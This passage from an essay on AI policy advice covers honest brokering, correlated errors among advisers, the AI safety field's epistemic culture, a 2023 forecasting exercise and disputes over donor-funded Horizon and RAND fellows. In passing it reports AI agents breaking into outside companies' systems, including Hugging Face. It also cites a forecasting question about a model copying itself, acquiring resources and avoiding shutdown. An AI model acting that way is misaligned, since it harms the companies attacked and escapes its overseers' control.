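Candour was easier by then because events had changed what lawmakers believed. Rogue AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems that summer, and the people giving the warnings had worked at the laboratories. The narrower approach persisted in Senator Amy Klobuchar's proposed bill, which Senator Ted Cruz hoped to advance. It addressed catastrophic risks from nuclear or biological threats enabled by AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The article reported little sign that a gridlocked Congress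 would pass a law. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, so an executive branch adviser who began by talking about extinction would have faced a much less receptive audience.

### Giving the full range of options

An alarmed lawmaker who asks what to do needs more than one option. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished issue advocates, who try to narrow an official's choices to the one they prefer, from honest brokers, who widen or clarify the choices so that the official can decide. He also described "stealth" advocates, who present their preferred policy as if the science required it.

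An honest broker can have strong views. Suppose the twin privately wants a ban on superintelligence. She can still give the senator a page with five options: leaving the law alone, asking companies for voluntary reports, requiring reports, licensing developers and imposing a ban. For each, she would give the cost and its supporters' best argument. She could add her own recommendation at the end, labelled as hers.

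The lawyer could have no view about extinction and still be a poor broker. If she only knows procurement, she may offer only contract terms, and the senator will never learn that anyone has proposed a licence. Similarly, Horizon says it takes no policy positions, but that doesn't show whether its fellows will give their offices a full list of options.

A senator can check a list of options more easily than he can check an adviser's motives. He can show the list to an industry lobbyist and a civil liberties group and ask each what is missing. Pielke thought that groups of experts with different views often make better brokers than individuals, since few people can describe every option fairly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a large group of this kind, tries to keep its reports relevant to policy without prescribing one. A commentary from Massey University warned that when scientists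 hold back from prescribing policy, interest groups with weaker evidence may fill the gap. The twin can prevent that by putting her recommendation under the list. She would be wise to draft the list with someone who disagrees with her.

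## How shared views affect the quality of a group's judgement

A senator who doubts the twin's advice can also ask other people. If he averages enough answers, the advisers' individual mistakes should partly cancel out, unless they tend to make the same ones. Whoever recruits the advisers has some control over how much their mistakes overlap.

### What twenty opinions are worth

Suppose the senator asks twenty advisers how many months an agency will need to write rules for testing AI models. Each adviser's error has the same variance, s², which measures how widely the errors spread. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is r, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. For n advisers, the variance of the average is

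s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The variance of the sum of the n errors has n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², and dividing it by n² gives the formula. Each error has a part that everybody shares, with variance rs², and a personal part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging divides the variance of the personal part by n and leaves the shared part unchanged.

With r at 0.5, the variance for twenty advisers is 0.525s², slightly worse than for two independent advisers. With r at 0.1, it is 0.145s², about as good as for seven independent advisers. Hiring more advisers barely helps when r is 0.5, because the variance can't fall below 0.5s².

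The table below assumes that a single adviser is typically wrong by ten months. A circle is a set of people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and errors in different circles are unrelated.

| Where the twenty advisers come from | Variance of their average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One circle | 0.525s² | 7.2 months |
| Fifteen from one circle, five from another | 0.338s² | 5.8 months |
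| Ten from each of two circles | 0.275s² | 5.2 months |
| Many sources, r = 0.1 throughout | 0.145s² | 3.8 months |

Replacing five of the twenty with outsiders removes more than a third of the variance. Even if the outsiders were worse judges, with twice the variance, the mixed group's variance would be only 0.375s².

Recruiting through one reading list and one social circle raises r, the correlation between advisers' errors. People who learn from the same books miss the same facts, and friends who check each other's reasoning pass on the same mistakes. If nothing on the list mentions how long government lawyers take to review a rule, all twenty advisers will guess too low, and the average of their guesses will be too low as well.

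Choosing people for their conclusions can give a group a shared error even if its members formed their views separately. Suppose 100 people study the evidence on AI catastrophe on their own, and the right estimate of the risk is 5%. Half of them conclude 2% and half conclude 8%, so their average is correct. If a programme recruits twenty people only from those who said 8%, all twenty estimates will be three points too high, and an agency that hires only from those who said 2% will have estimates three points too low. Self-selection can have the same effect without any decision by the programme, if people with one view are more likely to apply.

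Twenty doctors may agree that a leg is broken because it is broken, so agreement doesn't prove that people share an error. The formula is about mistakes, and nobody can count mistakes about a catastrophe that has not happened, so the values of r above are illustrations. A real group's r will differ from one question to another.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in a 2004 article that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers will do better than a group of the best individual performers. People often summarise this result as "diversity trumps ability".

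Suppose a reporting clause has four possible drafts, A to D, worth one to four points. An able adviser turns A or B into C but sees nothing wrong with C. A weaker adviser can only turn C into D. Averaged over the four starting drafts, the able adviser's final draft is worth 3.25 points and the weaker adviser's 2.75. Two copies of the able adviser still stop at C unless they start with D, while the able and the weaker adviser together always reach D.

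Hong and Page assumed that nobody ever makes a solution worse, that no single person always finds the best one, and that every solution short of the best can be improved by someone. They also assumed one top performer and a very large pool of candidates. Such a pool contains many copies of the top performer, so a group of the best individual performers consists entirely of copies and gets stuck wherever one of them would. A large enough random group includes every type of solver, so it never gets stuck.

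The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014 that the theorem is trivial, because its assumptions already contain its conclusion, and that it has no bearing on human diversity. She is right about the proof, which compares many copies of one person's abilities with everybody's abilities combined, but real experts are not copies of one another.

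The theorem also fits disputes about AI risk poorly because it assumes everyone agrees which draft is better. The twin and a sceptic would score a licensing bill differently, since its value depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The theorem still supports only a modest point about selection, which is that a foundation that picks the top twenty scorers on a single memo test may get people who overlook the same problems. The correlation formula supports mixed recruitment better because it doesn't assume that somebody always has the answer.

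### A study of the AI safety field

In 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues began studying people who work in the field. Their 2024 paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examines how social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the community going. It covers four places where the community forms its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

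The article concludes that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and that this community's recruitment and research reinforce each other. It opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and chooses a career in AI as a result.

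In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described the reading list as a canon of a few books, including one by Bostrom and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from philosophy and physics. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's work. Each of these factors could raise r.

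Open Philanthropy's interest in AI also began in a small circle. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, the foundation made AI a priority after informal talks with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that no academic field was the place to find expertise on the subject, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. If he was right, the foundation had no independent experts to consult. But by talking mainly to people who had raised the alarm, it could not learn how many careful people had considered the argument and rejected it.

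Some organisers of AI safety courses have the same worry. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum, describes newcomers who leave believing the conclusions while still confused by the arguments. If they join the field, their agreement with its views is not an independent judgement. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argued that researchers who built their own institutions had escaped academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A reader replied that this applied much less to AI governance research, the work most policy fellows do.

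Ahmed and colleagues gathered good evidence of how members of a community could come to share errors. They did not measure how often the members' judgements agreed or how accurate those judgements were, and they chose not to examine other communities in depth. A study of defence analysts might also find a canon, a few dominant funders and a habit of hiring friends. In an interview by Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled people wearing effective altruism clothing who told her they liked the community but disagreed with some of its ideas.

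Researchers who study present harms such as bias, often under the name AI ethics, also form a close-knit group. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed links among more than 6,000 papers and found that the safety and ethics fields were largely separate, with fragile connections between them. A foundation that replaced all its safety recruits with ethics researchers would therefore get a different set of shared errors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that safety researchers document their claims publicly, so that outsiders can challenge them even if the community stays close-knit.

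### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics also fear that a uniform and well-funded group will decide what everyone else discusses. In Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji worried that attention to extinction would steer lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian said that Congress has a very short attention span for technology, and that there was a sense that "we get one shot" before it moves on. On that view, hearings about superintelligence would displace hearings about problems such as faulty welfare software.

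Money and people could also displace other views. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views that displaced. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that even a conference meant to bring the safety and ethics fields together leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

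For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, showing them different accounts of AI's risks and then asking what worried them. Participants who had read catastrophic warnings were still highly concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the University of Zurich's account of the work, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

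The experiments are strong evidence that fear of extinction does not drive out a person's other fears. But they did not measure how Congress spends its time, and a senator can worry about both problems and have time for only one hearing. The newsletter post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in concluding from these results that the crowding-out claim is simply untrue.

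Members of Congress who discussed AI in 2023 returned to it in 2026, and at the April 2026 roundtable they raised present harms before extinction. A stricter test would count hearings, bills and grants on present harms before and after 2023, and compare them with those on other technology issues over the same years. Metcalf's claim about money would need a separate test, because a donor who pays for a fellowship on catastrophic risk might otherwise have given the money to malaria nets.

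### Forecasters who hardly moved

A foundation might hope that concerned and sceptical recruits will reach a better estimate by working together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which 22 people tried to do this. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters", generalists with very good records at predicting events, and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were experts whom Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had suggested.

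Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
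| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

A catastrophe meant human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, while severe harm also included the population halving or human well-being becoming very low. The sceptical and concerned groups agreed closely about how capable AI would become but disagreed about how fast the consequences would follow. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

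Even the small shift in estimates was partly due to events outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the deadlock.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise traced disagreement about existential risk to different beliefs about causes.

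Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said that demonstrations of danger would change their views more than theory. AI agents have since broken into companies' systems, so the same people might answer differently now, but the 2023 forecasts cannot show how differently.

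Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the more likely reason was that a trusted peer's change of mind is a sign of new evidence, though deference could also play a part. Either way, members of a group will tend to change their views together.

The exercise suggests that a mixed cohort will understand its disagreements better without resolving them. Someone then has to combine the estimates, and the result depends on the method. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the odds geometrically, another common method, gives 1.7%. The senator would do better to hear both estimates and the reasons for them.

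He might also find that the gap matters less than it seems. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Researchers who build AI fall between the two groups. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and the answers predate the events of 2026. Even so, a foundation that recruited machine learning experts without asking their views would probably get many who took the danger seriously.

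### Disagreement about policy and the assumptions experts share

Muehlhauser found that people who agree about the danger from AI often disagree about what to do. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Many thought the main threat was an AI with the wrong goals taking control, but the interviewer met more disagreement with the field's standard views than he had expected.

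Twenty concerned advisers may therefore make largely uncorrelated errors on a question such as licensing. Their disagreement helps less with questions that none of them raises. They could debate whether to license AI developers or only require reports from them without anyone mentioning that welfare agencies are buying faulty software, a problem the procurement lawyer would raise early.

Domain experts share assumptions too. Jenna Burrell and Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's article, argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that AI research is dominated by men who speak English, mostly White or Asian, and that a handful of countries produce most of the technology. It also cites the space shuttle Challenger. The people responsible for the shuttle had ample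 expertise, but they had all learned from the same nine lucky launches, and those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings before the tenth.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a similar charge from critics of AI safety, who say that its researchers are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular homes and so may miss what matters to other people. The charge is plausible, but much of that description also fits AI researchers in general, so hiring engineers who dismiss catastrophic risk would do little to address it.

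People in the same profession share assumptions, which is a good reason not to hire twenty procurement lawyers. But that doesn't justify hiring twenty people from AI safety reading groups instead, because a mix of lawyers, engineers and biologists will have learned from different mistakes. In the table of advisers, the gain came from adding a second circle, which did not need to be free of bias.

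### How common concern had become by 2026

If many kinds of people now fear an AI catastrophe, a recruit's fear is weaker evidence of whom they know or what they have read. The warnings that alarmed Congress in September 2026 came from Anthropic researchers, but AI lab staff had voiced concerns before. In 2024 Overthink's hosts described a report commissioned by the State Department, based on conversations with over 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, which found many concerns about safety.

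Statements by people who resign or speak to reporters cannot show what most of their colleagues think. Laboratory staff may also belong to the circle the critics describe. Ahmed and colleagues noted that its members had spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. A senator who hears the same warning from a fellow and a laboratory researcher may be hearing from two people who read the same forum. Geoffrey Hinton's warning is stronger evidence, since he spent decades building the technology before he came to fear it.

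Among the public, fear of catastrophe is widespread but usually ranks below other worries. Hoes and Gilardi's participants cared more about present threats. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. Ahmed told Overthink that the safety field runs its own polling organisations, so it is worth checking who wrote a poll's questions before relying on its figure for the share of people who fear extinction.

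Public hostility to AI also differs from the safety field's concern. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated but safety campaigners condemned. The article called the campaigners a technical community that had warned about AI's dangers before building a broad coalition.

A programme choosing among applicants in 2026 therefore learns less from an applicant's fear of catastrophe than it would have in 2021. It could learn more by asking what first persuaded them. An applicant who became worried while investigating an AI agent's break-in at her company probably makes different errors from one who became worried in a campus reading group, even if both now put the risk at 10%.

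## Fellows paid by outside donors: the dispute over Horizon and RAND

A donor gives money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit pays a fellow's salary, and the staff of the senator she works for decide what she does each day. Senate rules require the senator to report publicly who pays her, but he may never ask how she came to her views on AI risk. Critics say this arrangement lets donors shape policy from inside government. Horizon and the offices that take its fellows say it supplies expertise the government lacks. Since 2023 reporters have documented many of the payments and placements, but they have mostly inferred the donors' influence on policy.

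### From the donor to the host office

Horizon was not yet a legal entity when Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows in 2022. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had never run a nonprofit, so the foundation agreed to incubate the project while he ran it independently. Open Philanthropy then gave launch grants to the new organisation, which spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. Other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

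Grantable, a site that compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%) of this in 2023. The next largest funders were the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million). Both distribute money from other donors, and the filings do not show whose money went to Horizon, so Moskovitz and Tuna's share could be higher. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy.

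### Separate rules for agencies and for Congress

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets people from universities, nonprofits and state governments work temporarily in federal agencies. Politico and the Washington Examiner both wrote that it lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress as well as in agencies, but they seem to be wrong about Congress. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* defines a federal agency to include executive departments, the courts, the Library of Congress and a few other bodies, but it does not list the offices of senators, representatives or committees. The government's personnel office may add similar legislative agencies, but the House and the Senate each have their own rules for fellows with outside pay.

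Under the IPA, an agency can take someone for up to two years and extend the assignment by two more. The Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, lets the agency pay all, some or none of the cost. The person must first have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the organisation that sends her. While in government, she may not take part in matters in which she or that organisation has a financial interest.

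Under the guidance, agencies also should not offer permanent posts to people on these assignments or use the law to help people change careers. This fits poorly with Horizon's aim of moving fellows into permanent public service, although agencies can also hire fellows by other routes. Neither newspaper discussed this.

Congress has a different worry, that private donors will supplement members' office budgets. Both chambers forbid this but make an exception for fellowships that mainly serve to educate the fellow. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow paid mainly by one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. Another passage applies the restriction to any outside entity that funds the programme. If a fellow with outside pay stays longer than four weeks, the senator must report the source and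 amount of that pay when the fellow starts, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves.

The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) tells offices not to give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit her sponsor or anyone else she is affiliated with. In one of its examples, a scientist whom a pharmaceutical company continues to pay may work for the Science Committee, but not on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The Ethics Committee concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against fellows, because they are not House employees.

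The twin could therefore spend all day on AI rules at the Department of Commerce, provided that neither she nor Horizon had a financial stake in them. In the Senate, whether she could work on AI depends on what "interest" means. If the word covers only money, she can do so unless her funder stands to profit. If it also covers causes a funder wants to advance, a fellow paid by a foundation that wants stricter AI rules should stay away from the testing bill. But on that reading a cancer charity's fellow could not work on cancer research either, which would rule out much of what fellows have always done.

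### What Politico documented in 2023

Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in Politico on 13 October 2023. He reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two fellows attending.

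Bordelon also traced financial and personal ties between Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He said he would put any returns back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said the money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares.

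The critics whom Bordelon quoted inferred from these facts that the fellows would turn Congress towards distant dangers and towards licensing, which would protect the leading companies. Bordelon did not identify a clause that a fellow had written to suit a donor. The companies also disagreed about licensing, which weakens the inference. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license developers, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed the idea a few months earlier. Levine argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies and leave smaller ones alone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian replied that limits on who may work on risky AI would favour whoever was already ahead. Nobody could have worked out which side a donor's fellows should take just from knowing that the donor owned part of Anthropic.

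Politico asked the host offices about their fellows. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decided policy and that his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI and worked mostly on a commission on biotechnology. The Senate Commerce Committee had since hired its fellow, who had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law funding semiconductors and research. Rounds's office did not reply. Blumenthal's spokesperson said that the senator made his own decisions but would not say whether the fellow was helping with his licensing plan. That plan is the only clear case of a particular bill in a fellow's office matching a donor's concern, and the fellow's role in it remains unknown.

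Other journalists retold the story in stronger terms. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, so the fellows were hardly secret, although few people outside the field would have known to look there.

### RAND's grants and its advice to the White House

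RAND, the research institute whose staff Open Philanthropy's grantmakers often consulted, has a different role in the dispute because its researchers advise government from outside. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, founded the Georgetown think tank where Horizon's co-founder once worked, then served in the Biden White House before moving to RAND. In September 2023 he became one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion.

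On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the founder of eBay set up. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He added that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed that he had sent the email and said he had wanted privacy because the document was unfinished.

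This is the clearest documented case of someone in the network promoting a specific law. But Alstott was an outside researcher, not a fellow in a senator's office, and Senate rules let outside organisations send advice and even draft bills to staff. The email and the grant came in the same month, though this is weak evidence that one caused the other, because a foundation worried about AI will look for researchers who already share that worry. RAND said that no funder could influence its analysis.

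That December Politico reported that RAND had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's spokesman said that it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. According to a letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Politico found that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, and the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. The order introduced broad reporting requirements for AI companies, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

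An AI researcher, whom the partisan commentary site Liberty Nation quoted from Politico, argued that a think tank provides technical assistance when it helps an administration draft its own priorities, but runs an "influence operation" when it first recommends the key provisions. RAND's employees were divided. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that some feared the institute had become a vehicle for effective altruist ideas after taking Open Philanthropy's money.

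RAND's influence on the order is well documented. Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. It is much less clear that Open Philanthropy's funding led RAND to give that advice. Matheny had worked on technology and security in government before he ran RAND, and Open Philanthropy gave that record as a reason for a later gift. If the foundation chose him because he already agreed with it, its money could have enlarged his staff and reach without changing his recommendations.

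### Fellows and the controls on chips

The Washington Examiner made a similar argument about Horizon in 2025, focusing on controls on selling advanced chips to China. It found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned the controls. One, on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". The other had worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, and studied there how they might reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

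The newspaper also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. His office had worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

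The argument links a common funder to a fellow's placement, and then to a later policy the funder would like. The last step is weak here because national security hawks also favour export controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office like Banks's would sponsor such a bill 60% of the time without its fellow's influence and 80% of the time with it. Someone who began with even odds that she had influence should put the chance at 57% after seeing the office sponsor the bill.

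Reporters also choose which offices to write about. The Examiner counted fifteen Horizon fellows in congressional offices. If they worked in fifteen different offices, and each office had a one-in-ten chance of sponsoring a bill that Open Philanthropy liked, whoever its fellow was, there would be a 79% chance that at least one office would do so. Comparing these offices with similar ones that had no fellow would provide much better evidence, but nobody seems to have done that.

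The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which drew on documents it had obtained under freedom of information law. It reported that Matheny used the IPA to bring staff into the White House from the Georgetown think tank he had founded, though it named only Ben Buchanan. Open Philanthropy had given the think tank $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the controls, but the administration rescinded the rule.

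According to the documents, Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Taxpayers therefore ultimately paid him, whereas in a Horizon placement the nonprofit covers the salary. Anthropic wrote its letter after the policy existed, so the letter shows that the company liked the controls but not that it had asked for them.

Senator Ted Cruz had made a harsher charge in 2024, in letters to federal agencies about AI staff hired through the IPA. He wrote that large technology companies were shaping the administration's AI policy from the inside, and named Moskovitz. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. According to the article, Buchanan's ties to the think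 tank do not mean that it or its donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

### The claim of a coordinated campaign

In autumn 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the broadest accusation so far, claiming that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown in AI development. The article does not name Horizon or RAND, but it relies on the same kinds of connection and cites more people and dates.

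The newspaper starts with the disclosure in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in response. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits helped with the letter. An outside investigation of the break-in came out in August, followed by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of slowing down. The newspaper links the people involved through former employers, shared donors and old accounts on the EA Forum.

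Its best evidence of planning concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, using an account less than a week old. He had clearly arranged publicity for his departure, as people who resign in protest often do, but that does not show that anyone planned the letter, the investigation and the essay together. The newspaper produced no message, budget or participant's account describing a joint plan.

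A simpler explanation fits most of its timeline. People who had worried about AI for ten years, and had therefore met at the same conferences and applied to the same funders, all reacted when something they feared happened. They may well have discussed it. Shared membership makes coordination easier, but it also makes similar behaviour likely without coordination, so it does little to show whether they coordinated.

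### Objections that do not depend on a fellow's views

Tim Stretton works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or brief lawmakers where their backers could gain. He called the Horizon arrangement a conflict of interest in which the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress. This overstates the industry's role, since Horizon's money came from a foundation, although the foundation's main donor held shares in an AI company.

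Stretton's objection would be the same if Horizon chose fellows by lottery. If it sent the senator the procurement lawyer, who thinks that talk of extinction is overblown, she would still know who had paid for her year in Washington and who might pay for her next one. The public would still have reason to wonder whether the money influenced her work. Evidence that Horizon's fellows disagree with one another therefore does not address his objection.

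Stretton had made the argument before the dispute over AI, in testimony to a House committee during the pandemic. In that testimony, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, he said that even the appearance of a conflict of interest could damage public trust. He also answered the objection that there is little point in having an expert who is not allowed to work on her own subject. He said that fellowships exist to educate the fellows, not to give offices free labour.

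The requirement that fellowships serve an educational purpose is a serious difficulty for Horizon, which says it exists to meet government's need for talent. If Congress enforced the requirement strictly, an office could not take a lawyer chiefly because it needed someone who understands contracts. But Horizon does train its fellows, and a year in the Senate teaches a newcomer a great deal. Most fellowships probably both educate the fellow and meet the office's needs, and the rules leave the senator to judge which purpose comes first.

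David Skaggs, the former congressman who asked for full disclosure, had also chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a supposedly independent foundation. The comparison works because many people who share the lobby's aims would still want to know about the funding. But Open Philanthropy had published its grant, and Horizon's website named fellows and their host offices, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to hide the connection.

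The Senate's forms can nonetheless leave the donor out. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* noted that an intermediary need not disclose where its money comes from. Fellows in one programme correctly named it as their sponsor, and their forms did not mention that its backers included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. A Horizon fellow's form could likewise name Horizon without mentioning Moskovitz.

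POGO checked 230 Senate placements made through the American Association for the Advancement of Science between 2008 and 2018 and found that fellows had submitted both required forms in only 30% of cases. Of the reports that the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14% omitted the source of the fellow's pay. These figures predate Horizon and do not measure its record, but they suggest that disclosure has been a weak safeguard in general.

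### How far the replies go

Horizon's main reply is that the host directs the work. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows and hosts choose the subjects, which have included technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for fairness. One fellow helped run the government's programme of free home COVID tests. This is good evidence against donors giving fellows orders, but weaker evidence against subtler influence, since a senator who has the final say still depends on his staff to tell him what the choices are.

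Horizon has placed fellows with both parties, which counters a charge of party bias. Nine fellows went to Republican offices in Congress and six to Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also recruited from Horizon. Founders Pledge cited the bipartisan advisory board in its case for donating to Horizon. But the count does little to settle whether the donor has an agenda, because a donor who wants both parties to take AI risk seriously would also want fellows in both.

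Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for fellows in Congress. They are right, and POGO's own examples include sponsors with much more direct interests. The American Nuclear Society paid a fellow $60,000 in the year he worked on an energy bill that would probably have benefited its members. POGO said the arrangement looked like a conflict of interest, but did not claim that the society had used him to change the bill. Horizon is therefore not unusual, though Stretton would say that both arrangements need better rules.

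One critic said in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that the money supporting AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favor of Horizon's side. If one circle of donors funds most of the outside experts on a subject, a busy office may hear only what that circle thinks is important, even when every fellow is honest and hard-working. Levine answered that Open Philanthropy also funds many people who do not share its concern about catastrophe.

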